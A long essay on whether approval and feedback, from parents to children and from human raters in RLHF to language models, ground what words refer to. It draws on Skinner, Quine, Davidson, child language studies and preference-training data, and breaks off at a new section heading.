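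The uranium example also rules out one candidate for the deciding difference, that the learner has never been in contact with the thing a word names. Most people have never been in contact with uranium, yet the word is still grounded for them. A lack of contact with anything at all is harder to dismiss. A schoolchild who hears about uranium has already handled stones and metal spoons, and she may understand "a heavy metal" partly through them. A model trained only on text has had no such encounters, so the uranium example can't show that testimony would be enough without them.

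## The case that caregivers and children share a world that raters and models do not

A schoolchild who hears about uranium has already handled stones and spoons, usually near adults who could see them too. Critics can therefore answer the tu quoque reply by accepting that children learn words from approval but denying that children are a counterexample. When a daughter says "goat", her mother's "yes" depends on a goat they can both see, whereas a rater and a model have no such shared object. The best-known arguments that a shared object matters come from a psychologist and two philosophers, who were writing about people long before today's chatbots.

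### Approval that follows the thing

The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1957), in *Verbal Behavior*, explained speech by its consequences. People reinforce a remark when they follow it with something, such as praise, that makes the speaker more likely to repeat it. Skinner coined the word "tact" for a remark that a particular object, event or property prompts because other people have regularly reinforced it when that thing was present. He chose the name to suggest contact with the physical world. (This is the book that Chomsky attacked in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*.)

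In Skinner's main example, a child and an adult are both looking at something red. The child says "Red" and the adult says "Right!" The adult's approval depends on both the word she hears and the colour she sees, so she would not approve if the child said "Red" when the thing was green.

Skinner thought it an advantage that "Right!" is the same whatever the child is naming. A thirsty child who says "milk" and gets milk has learned a request, and whether she makes it depends largely on her thirst. If she gets only "Right!", her saying the word depends less on any particular need and more on the milk in front of her. A listener can therefore learn about the surroundings from this kind of naming, which Skinner called a tact, and about the speaker from a request. Skinner doubted that real approval is ever neutral enough to remove the influence of the speaker's needs entirely. But on his account,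 approval doesn't have to carry information about the thing named, as long as people give it only when that thing is present.

Words for pain are harder to teach because the adult can't feel the child's toothache. Skinner thought people manage it in four ways. Adults may rely on something visible that usually comes with pain, such as a blow or a cut, or on the child's behavior, such as groaning and holding her jaw. The child may also extend a word she first learned for public things, as adults do when they call a feeling "agitated". Or she may learn a word for something she visibly does, and keep using it when she does it too slightly for others to notice. None of these is fully reliable, and nobody can disprove a man's claim that he has a headache when he wants to get out of a chore. Skinner concluded that we learn words for inner events less precisely than words for objects, but he had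 no doubt that we learn them.

### What the parent has to see

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) compared a word for pain with a word for a colour. Adults reward a child's "Ouch" when she winces or when they see her get hurt. They reward "Red" when they see her looking at something red, so their approval depends partly on red light reaching their own eyes. Used this way, "Red" is an observation sentence, which people accept or reject according to what they can observe at that moment.

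Quine's discussion of "square" explains why it helps that the adult is looking too. When several people look at a square tile, each sees it from a different angle, so the shape on each person's retina is different. The simplest rule for the child would be to say "square" whenever the image in her own eye was square. But adults standing elsewhere would then reject some of her uses of the word and expect it in cases where she hadn't used it. Their approval teaches her to apply the word according to the shape of the tile rather than the shape of her own image. Quine calls this the "objective pull" of language. Critics of RLHF can use it to argue that approval connects words with objects only when the people approving see the same objects as the learner from a different position. A rater's approval can't have this effect if she looks only at the model's response.

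Even when a child and caregiver share a scene, the caregiver's approval teaches the child only part of what she needs to talk about objects. In *The Roots of Reference* (1973), Quine says that how children learn observation sentences is not very mysterious, but that learning to speak of objects takes longer. For that, a child needs the plural and words like "same" and "another". A child who can only say "Goat" when a goat is present cannot say whether it is the goat she saw earlier or a different one. Children have to learn these words from how people combine them with others, because there is nothing to point at.

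### Which cause a word is about

Donald Davidson, in *The Second Person* (1992), asks what makes it true that the child is responding to the red thing or the tile, which has seemed obvious so far. The question grew out of a dispute with Quine over, as James describes it, where to locate the stimulus that gives an observation sentence its interpretation.

In Davidson's example, a babbling child is rewarded for making a sound like "table" near a table. After enough repetitions, she says "table" when there are tables around. Light from the table reaches her eyes, nerves fire, and she speaks. Each stage helps to cause the word, and each recurs whenever she sees a table and names it. The stimulation of her nerves even seems a better candidate than the table for what she is responding to, because a good enough illusion would produce the stimulation and the word without any table, while a table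 in a dark room would produce neither. Watching her for longer doesn't show which one she is responding to, because every new table she sees comes with its own stimulation.

If the child's mother is across the room, light from the table reaches her eyes too. She finds tables similar to one another, and likewise the child's utterances of "table". Neither is responding to the stimulation in the other's eyes. If we trace a line back from each of them, the lines meet at the table. Davidson calls this triangulation, after the method of locating a distant object by sighting it from two positions. He thinks a second creature is needed for there to be any answer to what the child is responding to, not just for us to find that answer.

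Davidson thinks language requires more than triangulation. The two creatures must also react to each other, so the child has to notice that her mother responds similarly when the child makes similar sounds. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), he adds that anyone with beliefs must grasp the difference between being right and seeming right. In a sense, a sunflower that turns towards a lamp has made a mistake, but it can't think that it has. Davidson argues that only communication with someone else can supply this distinction.

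A rater and a model fit triangulation badly. According to *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, in the basic case two people respond to the same thing around them at roughly the same time as they respond to each other's responses. When a prompt asks a model to describe a table, the model responds to the prompt, and the rater later reads both the prompt and the response. The nearest shared cause of the model's response and the rater's is a piece of text. If triangulation determines what words are about, the model's "table" seems to be about text, as critics who think its words lead only to other words would expect.

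### Whether a second observer settles it

The lines may meet in more than one place, however. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, imagines two people who watch the news and exclaim at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the broadcast signal, the activity in the studio and the distant event in the report. Similarly, whatever caused the table to exist is also a common cause of what the mother and the child say. Ludwig argues that we choose the table as the relevant cause because we see tables as belonging together and assume that the child does too. This is a reasonable assumption about another human being, but it comes from our knowledge of human psychology and not from the triangle.

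*Triangulation* (2021), a philosopher's blog post about Davidson's argument, raises a related doubt. A neurologist studying a dog's bark might find it natural to pick out an event in the dog's brain as the stimulus. The post argues that if the choice of stimulus depends on what observers find natural, it is unclear why it takes two observers rather than a solitary thinker.

On the theory that Coelho Mollo and Millière use, a child's internal state is about whichever of its causes explains why the state was useful to her, and identifying that cause doesn't require a second person. A state that carries information about tables helps her walk round them and find her lunch, so it can be about tables even if nobody else is in the room.

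These objections weaken the argument that a model's words are about text. A historian who rates an answer about the fall of Constantinople got her beliefs from books, and the model learned from text that goes back to some of the same chronicles. Her rating and the model's answer can therefore both be traced back past the text to the siege itself. She is also more likely to sort good answers from bad ones by what happened in 1453 than by their wording. But this doesn't show that the model's words are about the siege. The rater and the model have both the text and the siege in common, and the presence of a rater doesn't determine which of the two the model's words are about. We also have much less reason to assume that a model groups things as we do than that a child does.

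### The repaired objection

Critics can learn from triangulation without accepting it. Skinner, Quine and Davidson all describe adults whose reactions to a child's word depend on the thing the child is naming. This suggests revising the approval-versus-truth objection to say that approval grounds words only when the approver responds to the thing spoken of. On this version, a mother's approval can help ground the word "goat" because she responds to the goat, but a rater's approval can't because the rater responds to text.

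The repaired objection no longer applies to all approval, and it gives a reason that bears on grounding. If a mother said "yes" to "goat" just as often when there was no goat, her approval couldn't favour internal states that carry information about goats. The objection is also consistent with the case of the girl whose parents hear her only over an intercom, since her words can still be grounded by seeing goats for herself. So to conclude that a model's words are ungrounded, critics also need the premise that the model has no other source of grounding.

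The meaning of "responds to" determines what the objection rules out. Read strictly, it requires the approver to perceive the thing together with the learner, while a looser reading requires only that her approval depend, directly or indirectly, on what the thing is like.

### A rater who knows the facts

Suppose the historian rates the two answers about the fall of Constantinople, 1453 and 1435. She can't see the siege, but if the city had fallen in 1435, her books would presumably give that date and she would have chosen 1435. Her approval therefore depends on the event. On the loose reading, she is responding to the thing spoken of, so the repaired objection doesn't apply to her rating.

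The sources of the objection support the loose reading. Quine allows that an adult may approve a child's "Red" on indirect evidence, without seeing the object. Skinner describes a person who answers the phone and says "Telephone for you". The listener can't hear the caller, but he goes to the phone and says "Thanks!" By acting on the remark, he soon finds out whether it was true, and he stops being grateful if the call is for someone else. A rater who runs a computer program that the model has written is in a similar position, but one who reads an answer and goes on to the next can judge it only by what she already knows or looks up.

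Critics could point out that in both examples the speaker perceives the thing, even if the listener doesn't. The child sees red and the person at the phone hears the caller, but the model has only text. Another of Skinner's examples helps show how much the speaker's perception matters. A blind man learns the names of objects on a tray by touching them, while his teacher identifies them by sight. Skinner considers this arrangement perfectly satisfactory because what the man feels corresponds closely to what the teacher sees.

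What the model receives would have to correspond to the facts in the same way. Text about the date of a famous siege corresponds to them quite well, but text about disputed or obscure events less so. The blind man can also pick up an object again if he doubts what he was told, whereas a model trained only on text can only compare one text with another.

The repaired objection is much stronger against a rater who doesn't know the facts and doesn't look them up. She relies on signs such as confident prose, much like a parent who hears "my tooth aches" and relies on seeing the child's hand on her jaw. But the child has the toothache, so the pain can influence how she uses the word even when her parents judge her use badly. The model has no such contact with Constantinople to make up for a poor rater.

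### Words with nothing to point to

Critics can exclude the historian as well by insisting on the strict reading. But that reading is hard to apply to "toothache", since no parent perceives the child's pain, and harder to apply to words like "yesterday" and "Africa".

A father can't point to yesterday, but if his daughter says they saw a goat yesterday and the trip was last week, he can correct her because he remembers it. His reply depends on something they both perceived, although it is no longer there. The strict reading could be stretched to include shared memories. "Africa" is harder to fit under that reading, because neither of them may ever have been there. She hears that it is large and far away and has lions, and he approves or corrects what she says based on what he has read, as the historian does when rating a model's answers.

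Skinner considered a similar case, the name "Caesar". Leaving aside statues and pictures, he denied that it can be a tact for anyone alive today. A modern speaker says "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" in response to other words, and a chain of speakers links those words to someone who responded to Caesar in person. Historians prefer primary sources, he suggested, because long chains are probably faulty. A modern historian is therefore connected to Caesar through other people, much as Cojocariu says the model is connected to the world. Yet few critics would say that the historian's word "Caesar" is tied only to her teachers' approval.

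Quine explains how words like these can depend on others that people learned more directly. Nobody can point to a molecule, but a child can see that a gnat is smaller than a bee and a speck of dust smaller than a gnat, and can then understand talk of even smaller things. She has to learn the rest from how people use "molecule" in sentences about physics. Quine compares a theory to an arch in which some blocks rest on the ground and the others rest on blocks. "There was copper in it", which a chemist says when a liquid turns green, is one of the higher blocks, and a sentence about Africa would be another.

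This suggests a better version of the repaired objection, which applies the strict reading only to the basic words on which the others depend. A learner must acquire these from people who perceive the same things she does, and can then learn the rest from people who don't. Children meet this condition, but models trained only on text don't. The condition matters for grounding because without these basic words, words would be grounded only in other words.

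This version of the objection has little to do with approval, however. A child might get her base from looking at and handling things, with other people present but nobody praising or correcting what she says. Davidson notes that his argument doesn't depend on rewards, only on people generalising in similar ways from what they meet. If he is right, even perfectly informed raters wouldn't give a text-only model the base it lacks, and the objection would apply equally to a model that had never received a rating.

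## The case that feedback grounds words in neither

If children can learn their basic words without praise or correction, comparing parents' approval with raters' may be a mistake. On this view, feedback only adjusts what children and models already have, and doesn't tie their words to things. A child's words are about the world because she perceives it while people talk, and a model's words, if they are about the world at all, get that connection from pretraining.

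### Learning that nobody rewards

For children, this view goes back to the dispute between Skinner and Chomsky. Skinner held that children can't learn to speak unless something reinforces what they say. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky calls this claim empty because Skinner lets almost anything count as reinforcement. On Skinner's account, a child alone in the nursery reinforces herself by making aeroplane noises, and readers reinforce a writer centuries after he wrote. Chomsky concludes that in these passages "X is reinforced by Y" means little more than "X likes Y". If so, the claim doesn't show whether children need anyone's approval to learn to speak.

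Chomsky then takes reinforcement in a stricter sense and argues that animals can learn without it. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward made far fewer errors, once there was food in it, than rats that had never explored it. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. *An Orderly Arrangement of Well-Known Facts* (Catania, 1997) reports MacCorquodale's reply that Chomsky's criticisms applied to Clark Hull's learning theory and not to Skinner's. That seems fair for the animal experiments, because they test the idea that a reward must reduce a drive such as hunger. Chomsky himself notes that Skinner rejected that idea, and without it the view from the window still counts as a reward.

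The reply has less force against what Chomsky says about children. He offers the everyday observations that an immigrant family's young child can learn a second language perfectly from other children in the street, while the parents practise hard and never master its subtleties, and that children also pick up words from television and adults' conversation. These observations don't rule out feedback, since playmates who can't understand a child will say "what?" just as parents do. But Chomsky accepts that reinforcement "undoubtedly plays a significant role", and denies only that children need adults to shape their speech carefully.

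He speculates that when people see a word used for a few things, their brains may automatically work out which other things it covers. A girl who has heard two goats called "goat" could then apply the word to a third without anyone's approval. Something like this must happen, because parents aren't there to approve every use of a word.

### A boy who could not speak

A child who has never spoken would be harder for Skinner to explain, because adults would have had no speech to reward. Eric Lenneberg described such a child in *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (1962), a boy who had never been able to make the movements of speech because of congenital anarthria. He could still answer grammatically complex questions and follow spoken instructions, even when they came from a tape recorder, without a speaker's glances or gestures to guide him.

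Stromswold and Lichtenstein, in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*, review this case and add another child, who also understood speech without difficulty but had essentially no speech because of developmental apraxia, a disorder that affects the planning of speech movements. Their own tests, which included 28 typically developing children, measured the ability to tell speech sounds apart. The results support Lenneberg's conclusion that perceiving speech doesn't depend on producing it, but they provide little evidence about reference. Lenneberg's boy is more relevant here, because someone who follows an instruction about an object has to connect the word with the object.

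The case is strong evidence that children can learn what words refer to without feedback on their own speech, such as saying "Red" and hearing "Right!" But the boy may still have learned from feedback on how he responded to other people's speech. If his mother asked for his shoes and he brought his hat, she could say "No, your shoes."

### Children whom adults seldom address

Adults in some communities say little to infants. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, made daylong recordings of ten children in southern Mexico, aged from two months to three years. On average, people spoke directly to each child for about 3.6 minutes an hour, though the children heard much more talk between other people. The children still started to babble, say words and combine words at about the same ages as children in Western studies.

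If children depended on replies from adults to learn words, we would expect these children to be late. But the evidence has limits. At 3.6 minutes an hour, a child hears about forty minutes of speech meant for her over an eleven-hour day, which could include a good deal of feedback. Audio recordings also miss smiles and pointing. The milestones are rough measures too, since a child can say her first word on time and still know fewer words than other children at three. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* (Dąbrowska, 2015) cites a large body of research showing that the amount and quality of the speech children hear affect their learning, particularly of vocabulary.

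Dąbrowska also discusses a boy for whom overhearing speech was not enough. Jim was the hearing child of deaf parents, who signed to each other but not to him. He watched a lot of television and sometimes played with hearing children, but had very little contact with hearing adults. At three years and nine months, he understood spoken language very poorly, and his sentences were about as long as those of a child a year younger. He supplied only 37% of the grammatical endings and small words that his sentences required, compared with 64–81% for children whose sentences were as long as his. He hadn't learned to sign either. Once adults began talking with him one to one, he improved quickly, and before he turned seven he was above his age level on most measures.

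Jim's history suggests that children need people to talk with them, but it doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of the rest of conversation. An adult who talks with a child also names what the child is looking at and chooses words the child can follow, neither of which television can do. It is also unclear how much of Jim's trouble involved reference. His sentences about "my house" and "my chimney" had hardly any grammar, but they still seem to have been about a house and a chimney.

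### A network that only watched and listened

Researchers can remove all feedback from a machine's training, though not from a child's life. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on still frames from 61 hours of video, paired with what people were saying at the time. The video came from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between the ages of six and 25 months. The training moved the vectors for a frame and an utterance closer together if the two had occurred at the same time, and further apart if they hadn't. The network produced no words and got no feedback from people about whether it was right.

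The team then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. The network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds, it was right only about 35% of the time. Later, Vong and Lake trained networks on recordings from three children and found that the networks could learn to match words with objects from each child's experience.

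These results show that what a child sees and hears contains enough information to link some words with the right sort of object without any reward, but not that children learn this way. The recordings presumably include many remarks that adults made in response to the child, such as "yes, that's a ball". The network used such a remark only as more speech to match with a picture, but the adult might have made it only because the child was holding up the ball.

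On the teleosemantic view, it is doubtful that the network's "ball" refers to balls at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that takes in images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in the pixels. Vong's network succeeded in training whenever it matched words with frames, so its task did not obviously require it to track anything beyond the frames. A child can also use the word to find a ball. If she hears that the ball is under the bed and goes to look, whether she finds it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of her. On this account, the things themselves can supply the standard of success that her words need, without her parents' approval.

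### Words that already have a meaning

Language models could also write sensible text before anyone rated their answers. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses this fact against the argument that ratings for accuracy help to ground a model's words. He says that the question of whether models mean anything arises because they perform so well, and that they perform well mainly because of pretraining. Without any tuning, GPT-3 did better on a range of language tasks than earlier, tuned models. He therefore finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing.

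Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Many simple animals represent things, while a complex system might produce impressive output without representing anything. Ratings could therefore introduce a new standard of success, the truth of a model's answers, even if they add little to its abilities. In their 2026 blog post, they also say that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, so "marginal" no longer describes it well. That point doesn't show much about raters, because some of the newer training uses automatic checks instead of people's judgements.

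The reply answers Grindrod's argument from performance, but he also has a different account of where a model's meanings come from. He argues that a model's words can have meaning because they belong to a public language that already has meaning. He doesn't think that pretraining gives a model's internal states a world-involving function. He points out that a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression referred to anything would probably learn to continue the text very well, and that this success wouldn't connect it with the world.

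Grindrod develops this idea in two ways. The first comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. The producers of "Aristotle" were people who could recognise Aristotle and add to what others knew about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer, who can use the name only because there were once producers. In Grindrod's view, a model is a consumer of every name it uses. It depends on people who have met the things named, but it uses the names as meaningfully as we use "Aristotle".

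The other way draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who thinks people keep copying a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. A new use of "goat" is meaningful if this usefulness helps explain why the word has appeared again. The word's usefulness doesn't help explain an ant's trail that happens to spell "goat". Grindrod argues that it does help explain a model's output, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use the word. He admits that this explanation works differently for a model than for a human speaker.

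Neither version depends on anyone approving what the speaker says. If a schoolchild says something false about Aristotle, the name still refers to Aristotle, whether or not her teacher approves. But Evans thought a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod leaves this requirement out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that without intentions, nothing determines which kind of bat a model's "bat" refers to. Grindrod points to a proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can determine this.

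Even if that works, Grindrod has explained how a model's words can be about goats without showing that anything inside the model is about goats. That may be enough to answer a critic who says the model's words are about approval, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model has any internal states that track goats.

### Learning the board from the moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pretraining might produce such states, though they are more tentative about this than about fine-tuning. The text that a model learns to predict can describe the same fact in many ways. A model could memorise separately that "1453" often follows "Constantinople fell in" and that "1503" follows "half a century after the city fell, in", or it could develop one state that carries the date and use it in both places. Training tends to favour the shared state because it makes better use of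 a limited number of parameters. If that state persists because it carries information about when the city fell, then carrying that information is its function, even though no rater was involved.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she turns them over and they become hers. A square can therefore change owner many times, and a list of moves doesn't record these changes. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board.

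Researchers nevertheless found internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move or held by the opponent. They then altered these states as if one disc had been turned over, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This tested whether the model used the states, since a state could carry information about the board without affecting the predictions. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, training selected these states because information about the position helps to predict legal moves, so their function is to track the board.

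This argument is harder to extend to ordinary writing. Anyone who knows the rules of the game can calculate the position of the discs from the list of moves, but no rule lets a reader calculate what happened in 1453 from the sentences in a history book. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case because they have fixed rules, which everyday language mostly lacks. They expect pretraining to ground a model's states only in limited areas.

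Grindrod's artificial language is less of a problem for them. Nothing in the world shaped the texts in that language, so a model trained on them would have nothing outside the language to track. The siege of Constantinople, however, helped to shape what people wrote about it. Shared mistakes are still as much of a problem here as with ratings, because a model predicts people's text better if it repeats their mistakes.

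### What happens to the reply and the objection

If perception connects children's words to the world, the tu quoque reply can no longer use children as its example. Approval may still affect which words a child uses and how she combines them, but a critic can say that her word "goat" was about goats before anyone approved of it.

This case weakens the objection too. Critics who conclude from the faults of ratings that a model's words are ungrounded must assume that grounding would have to come from feedback. If children's words are grounded without feedback, that assumption is false, and the model's words may have been grounded before it received its first rating. Critics can still argue that text alone can't ground anything, but that argument is not about ratings.

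Part of the reply still holds against a critic who might say that ratings spoil whatever grounding a model already had by turning its states towards what people like to hear. Adults praise and correct children for years, and the children's words stay connected with things, which suggests that approval doesn't generally spoil grounding. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a child keeps seeing goats while adults praise her, and a model trained only on text never sees any.

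### Where a word stops

None of the evidence about children rules out feedback altogether. Lenneberg's boy could learn from how people reacted to what he did, and the Tseltal children heard some speech directed at them every hour. More plausibly, children first connect many words with things in other ways, and feedback then helps correct those connections.

A child who calls a goat "doggie" may well have learned the word by hearing it while she looked at dogs. As Chomsky suggested, she has worked out for herself what else it covers, but she has included too much. She can't learn where the word stops from the dogs she has seen, but she can learn it from being told "That's a goat." She could also learn it by overhearing her father say "goat" to someone else, so she doesn't need to be corrected. But a correction comes just after her mistake and is about the animal she has in mind.

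A correction like this can affect what her word refers to. If she called every four-legged animal "doggie" all her life and never adjusted to how other people spoke, we might decide that she meant "four-legged animal", and the word would then be true of the goat. Feedback can therefore help settle which things a word refers to, even if the word already referred to something in the world before any feedback.

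Ratings could do something similar for a model. Suppose pretraining has left it with a state that fits both the facts about Constantinople and what people usually write about the city. The facts and the usual writing agree on most questions, so predicting text may do little to separate them. Where they differ, raters who know the history and choose the true answer would push the state towards the facts, but raters who share the popular mistake would push it towards what people usually write.

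## How much feedback there is and how soon it comes

Feedback can teach a child that "doggie" doesn't apply to goats only if it comes often enough and soon enough. A critic could argue that parents meet this condition and raters don't. Parents reply all day, usually within moments, whereas a model gets a limited number of judgements long after it has finished writing.

### Counting approvals

The best-known figures for children come from *The Early Catastrophe* (Hart and Risley, 2003). Hart and Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month until each child turned three, and counted the parents' affirmatives (encouraging words) and prohibitions. The last column of the table gives the combined total for a year, which Hart and Risley take to be 5,200 waking hours.

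| Families | Affirmatives per hour | Prohibitions per hour | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 32 | 5 | about 192,000 |
| Working-class | 12 | 7 | about 98,000 |
| On welfare | 5 | 11 | about 83,000 |

Researchers have long disputed how far this sample generalises. Hart and Risley began with friends who had babies and families they knew from a preschool, then picked others from birth announcements, favouring those likely to stay in the city. Only six of the families were on welfare. Most of the dispute concerns another figure from the study, a gap of about 30 million words between what the richest and poorest children heard. Education Week (2015) reported that later research supported the study's conclusions but not the size of its extrapolations. According to the Shanahan on Literacy blog post *Is There Really a 30 Million-Word Gap?*, Gilkerson and colleagues made 49,765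 hours of recordings in 329 homes, without an observer in the room, and found a gap of 4 million words. The yearly totals in the table involve the same kind of extrapolation, so they are rough.

Counts of prohibitions are a poor measure of feedback on speech, because they include cases such as a mother saying "no" when her son reaches for the stove. Transcripts of conversation are a better source. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022), in *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, analysed 367,774 exchanges involving 326 English-speaking children aged from ten months to four years. Each exchange consisted of a child's utterance, the caregiver's response or silence, and the child's next utterance. Only 2,235 of the responses were clarification requests, or about six in every thousand exchanges. A much more common signal was whether the caregiver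 answered within a second. Caregivers did so about 13 percentage points more often after speech-like sounds than after sounds such as crying or laughing.

Hart and Risley's figures allow a rough check on whether the amount of approval children hear affects what their words refer to. Children in professional families heard six times as many affirmatives per hour as children in families on welfare, and by the age of three their recorded vocabularies were about twice as large (1,116 words against 525). Approval may not be the cause, since the children in professional families also heard more than three times as many words overall. But Hart and Risley noticed that all the families gave their children much the same toys and talked to them about much the same things. Nothing suggests that children who heard "no" twice as often as "good" meant anything different by "ball".

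### From ratings to scores

Human ratings of models are fewer than one might expect. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022), about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference, an open collection that Nvidia released in 2025 and used to train reward models, contains just over 40,000 human comparisons. A child in any of Hart and Risley's groups would hear more affirmatives and prohibitions in a year than there are comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference.

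The larger preference datasets in recent training recipes often contain no human judgements. The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for OLMo 3 in 2025. The preference stage for the smaller OLMo 3 chat model used about 260,000 pairs of responses, and no rater had to compare them. For many pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model.

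The number of human ratings is also a poor measure of how much feedback a model receives, because the reward model supplies much more. In InstructGPT's final training, the reward model scored about 256,000 responses, roughly eight for every ranking that people had made. Developers can generate as many more scores as they like. For example, sampling 16 responses to each of 40,000 prompts gives the model 640,000 scores in a single pass. With direct preference optimisation, the model's only feedback is the preference pairs, though training may go over them more than once.

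However, the extra scores add no human judgments. The reward model produced all 256,000 of InstructGPT's scores using what it had learned from the same 33,000 rankings and from its own pretraining. If the contractors had shared a mistake about Constantinople, the reward model could have repeated it in every relevant score. The scores can therefore change the model much more than the rankings alone would, even though nobody has checked any more facts.

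### Replies that are only sometimes right

The amount of feedback needed depends on how reliable it is. A parent might say "what?" because a child's sentence was badly formed or because a passing lorry made it hard to hear. *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (Marcus, 1993) discusses noisy feedback, which is replies that are more common after one sort of sentence than another but can follow either.

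If parents reword 40% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 20% of her grammatical ones, a single rewording is very weak evidence that her sentence was ungrammatical. To judge correctly about 95% of the time whether a sentence is grammatical, she would have to say it roughly 50 times and count the rewordings. Marcus, responding to studies of real parents, calculated that a child would need to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical. He concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors.

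He also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error, and that some of the apparent feedback may result from how researchers classify replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so most of the children's sentences they repeat exactly will be grammatical. This pattern would appear even if parents paid no attention to their children's grammar.

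The figure of 85 assumes that a child keeps a separate tally for each sentence. But a child who noticed that "see dog", "want cookie" and "where shoe" all lack a word such as "the" or "a" could pool the replies to all of them. She would then need about 85 mistakes of the same kind, and children easily make that many. In transcripts of a girl called Eve, recorded from 18 to 28 months of age, such a word is missing 1,215 times.

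*Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) tested whether children do pool replies in this way, using transcripts that included Eve's. It followed three children through more than 9,000 uses of nouns that needed an article or a similar word, and recorded when adults supplied a missing article ("Sun fall down", "The sun fall down?"). More of these reformulations predicted less grammatical speech over the following weeks, whereas we would expect fewer errors if the children had treated them as corrections. Morgan and colleagues point out that a reformulation has no special form to mark it as a correction. A parent may also rephrase a correct sentence, answering "He turned the light on" with "Yes, he turned on the light".

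Chouinard and Clark are more optimistic. The children they studied often repeated the corrected part in their next turn, and rejected reformulations that got their meaning wrong. Adults also reformulated errors of pronunciation, word endings, word choice and syntax at similar rates, which weakens Marcus's objection that no feedback covers every type of error. But children may repeat a correction and still make the same mistake the next day. Morgan and colleagues looked at the longer term. In seminar slides, Fourtassi (2026) still lists it as an open question whether the cues children naturally receive help them learn grammar.

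Children can also ignore clear feedback. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, retells the case of a child who said "Nobody don't like me". The mother supplied the correct sentence eight times, and the child then said, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me." MacWhinney agrees with Marcus that parents' feedback is too inconsistent to rely on, but thinks that several ordinary kinds of learning can make up for it. Ramscar et al. (2013) stress one of them, learning from failed expectations. A girl who expects to hear "goed" and keeps hearing "went" gets evidence against "goed" without anyone replying to her.

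None of this favours children over models. A reward model has to pool ratings across prompts, because few prompts are rated more than once. It is trained to find what the preferred responses have in common, and pooling the ratings evens out raters' random mistakes.

Marcus's calculation is also about grammar, and it covers replies that a child can learn from only by counting them. When a girl calls an apple "orange" and her mother answers "That's an apple", the reply contains the right word, and the girl may need to hear it only once.

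### The difference a moment makes

Experiments with babies show how much timing can matter. In 2003, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West reported a study of whether a sign of approval would change how eight-month-olds babble. The babies played while their mothers sat nearby. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* traces the idea to research on cowbirds, whose females respond to songs they like with a wing stroke.

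According to the broadcaster KSL, after ten minutes of ordinary play, Goldstein's team had 15 of the mothers move closer to their babies, smile and touch them as soon as the babies made a sound. Another 15 mothers smiled and touched their babies just as often, but on a schedule copied from the first group, so their responses had no connection with what their own babies were doing. Science News' *Babble Rousers* reported that the babies who got well-timed responses began to make more complex, speech-like sounds. The babies in the other group did not show the same improvement.

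Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, repeated the comparison with speech in place of smiles. The babies were nine and a half months old. Some heard their mothers say drawn-out vowels or words that alternated consonants and vowels immediately after they babbled, while others heard such speech at times unrelated to their babbling. Only the first group changed how they babbled, producing more drawn-out vowels if they had heard those, and more syllables that alternated consonants and vowels if they had heard such words. They didn't copy their mothers' particular sounds, so they seem to have learned a general pattern and applied it to their own sounds.

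Well-timed responses can affect babies even when they don't come from a person. In *Did I just do that?*, six-month-olds learned within five minutes that their voices made coloured shapes appear on a tablet. The shapes grew when the baby got louder and vanished when the baby stopped. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* reports that babies vocalised more and more over three minutes when a non-human agent imitated them. Because a tablet can't understand or approve of what a baby does, its effect suggests that prompt responses help partly by letting babies notice that they caused them.

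Older children also seem sensitive to prompt replies. Nikolaus and colleagues analysed transcripts and found that the odds of a caregiver answering within a second were about twice as high when the child had said something intelligible. When a caregiver answered an intelligible utterance, the odds that the child's next utterance was also intelligible were nearly 1.5 times as high as when nobody answered. Children also spoke more clearly after a clarification request than just before it. These findings are observational, so a lively conversation might explain both the quick replies and the clear speech. They also cover only the child's next utterance, which may not reflect lasting change.

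All these studies measure the sounds that children make. A baby who babbles "ba-da" isn't referring to anything, and a toddler can pronounce "doggie" clearly while looking at a goat. The studies give good reason to think that delayed feedback slows learning to speak, but very little evidence about how it affects learning what words refer to.

### One score for a whole answer

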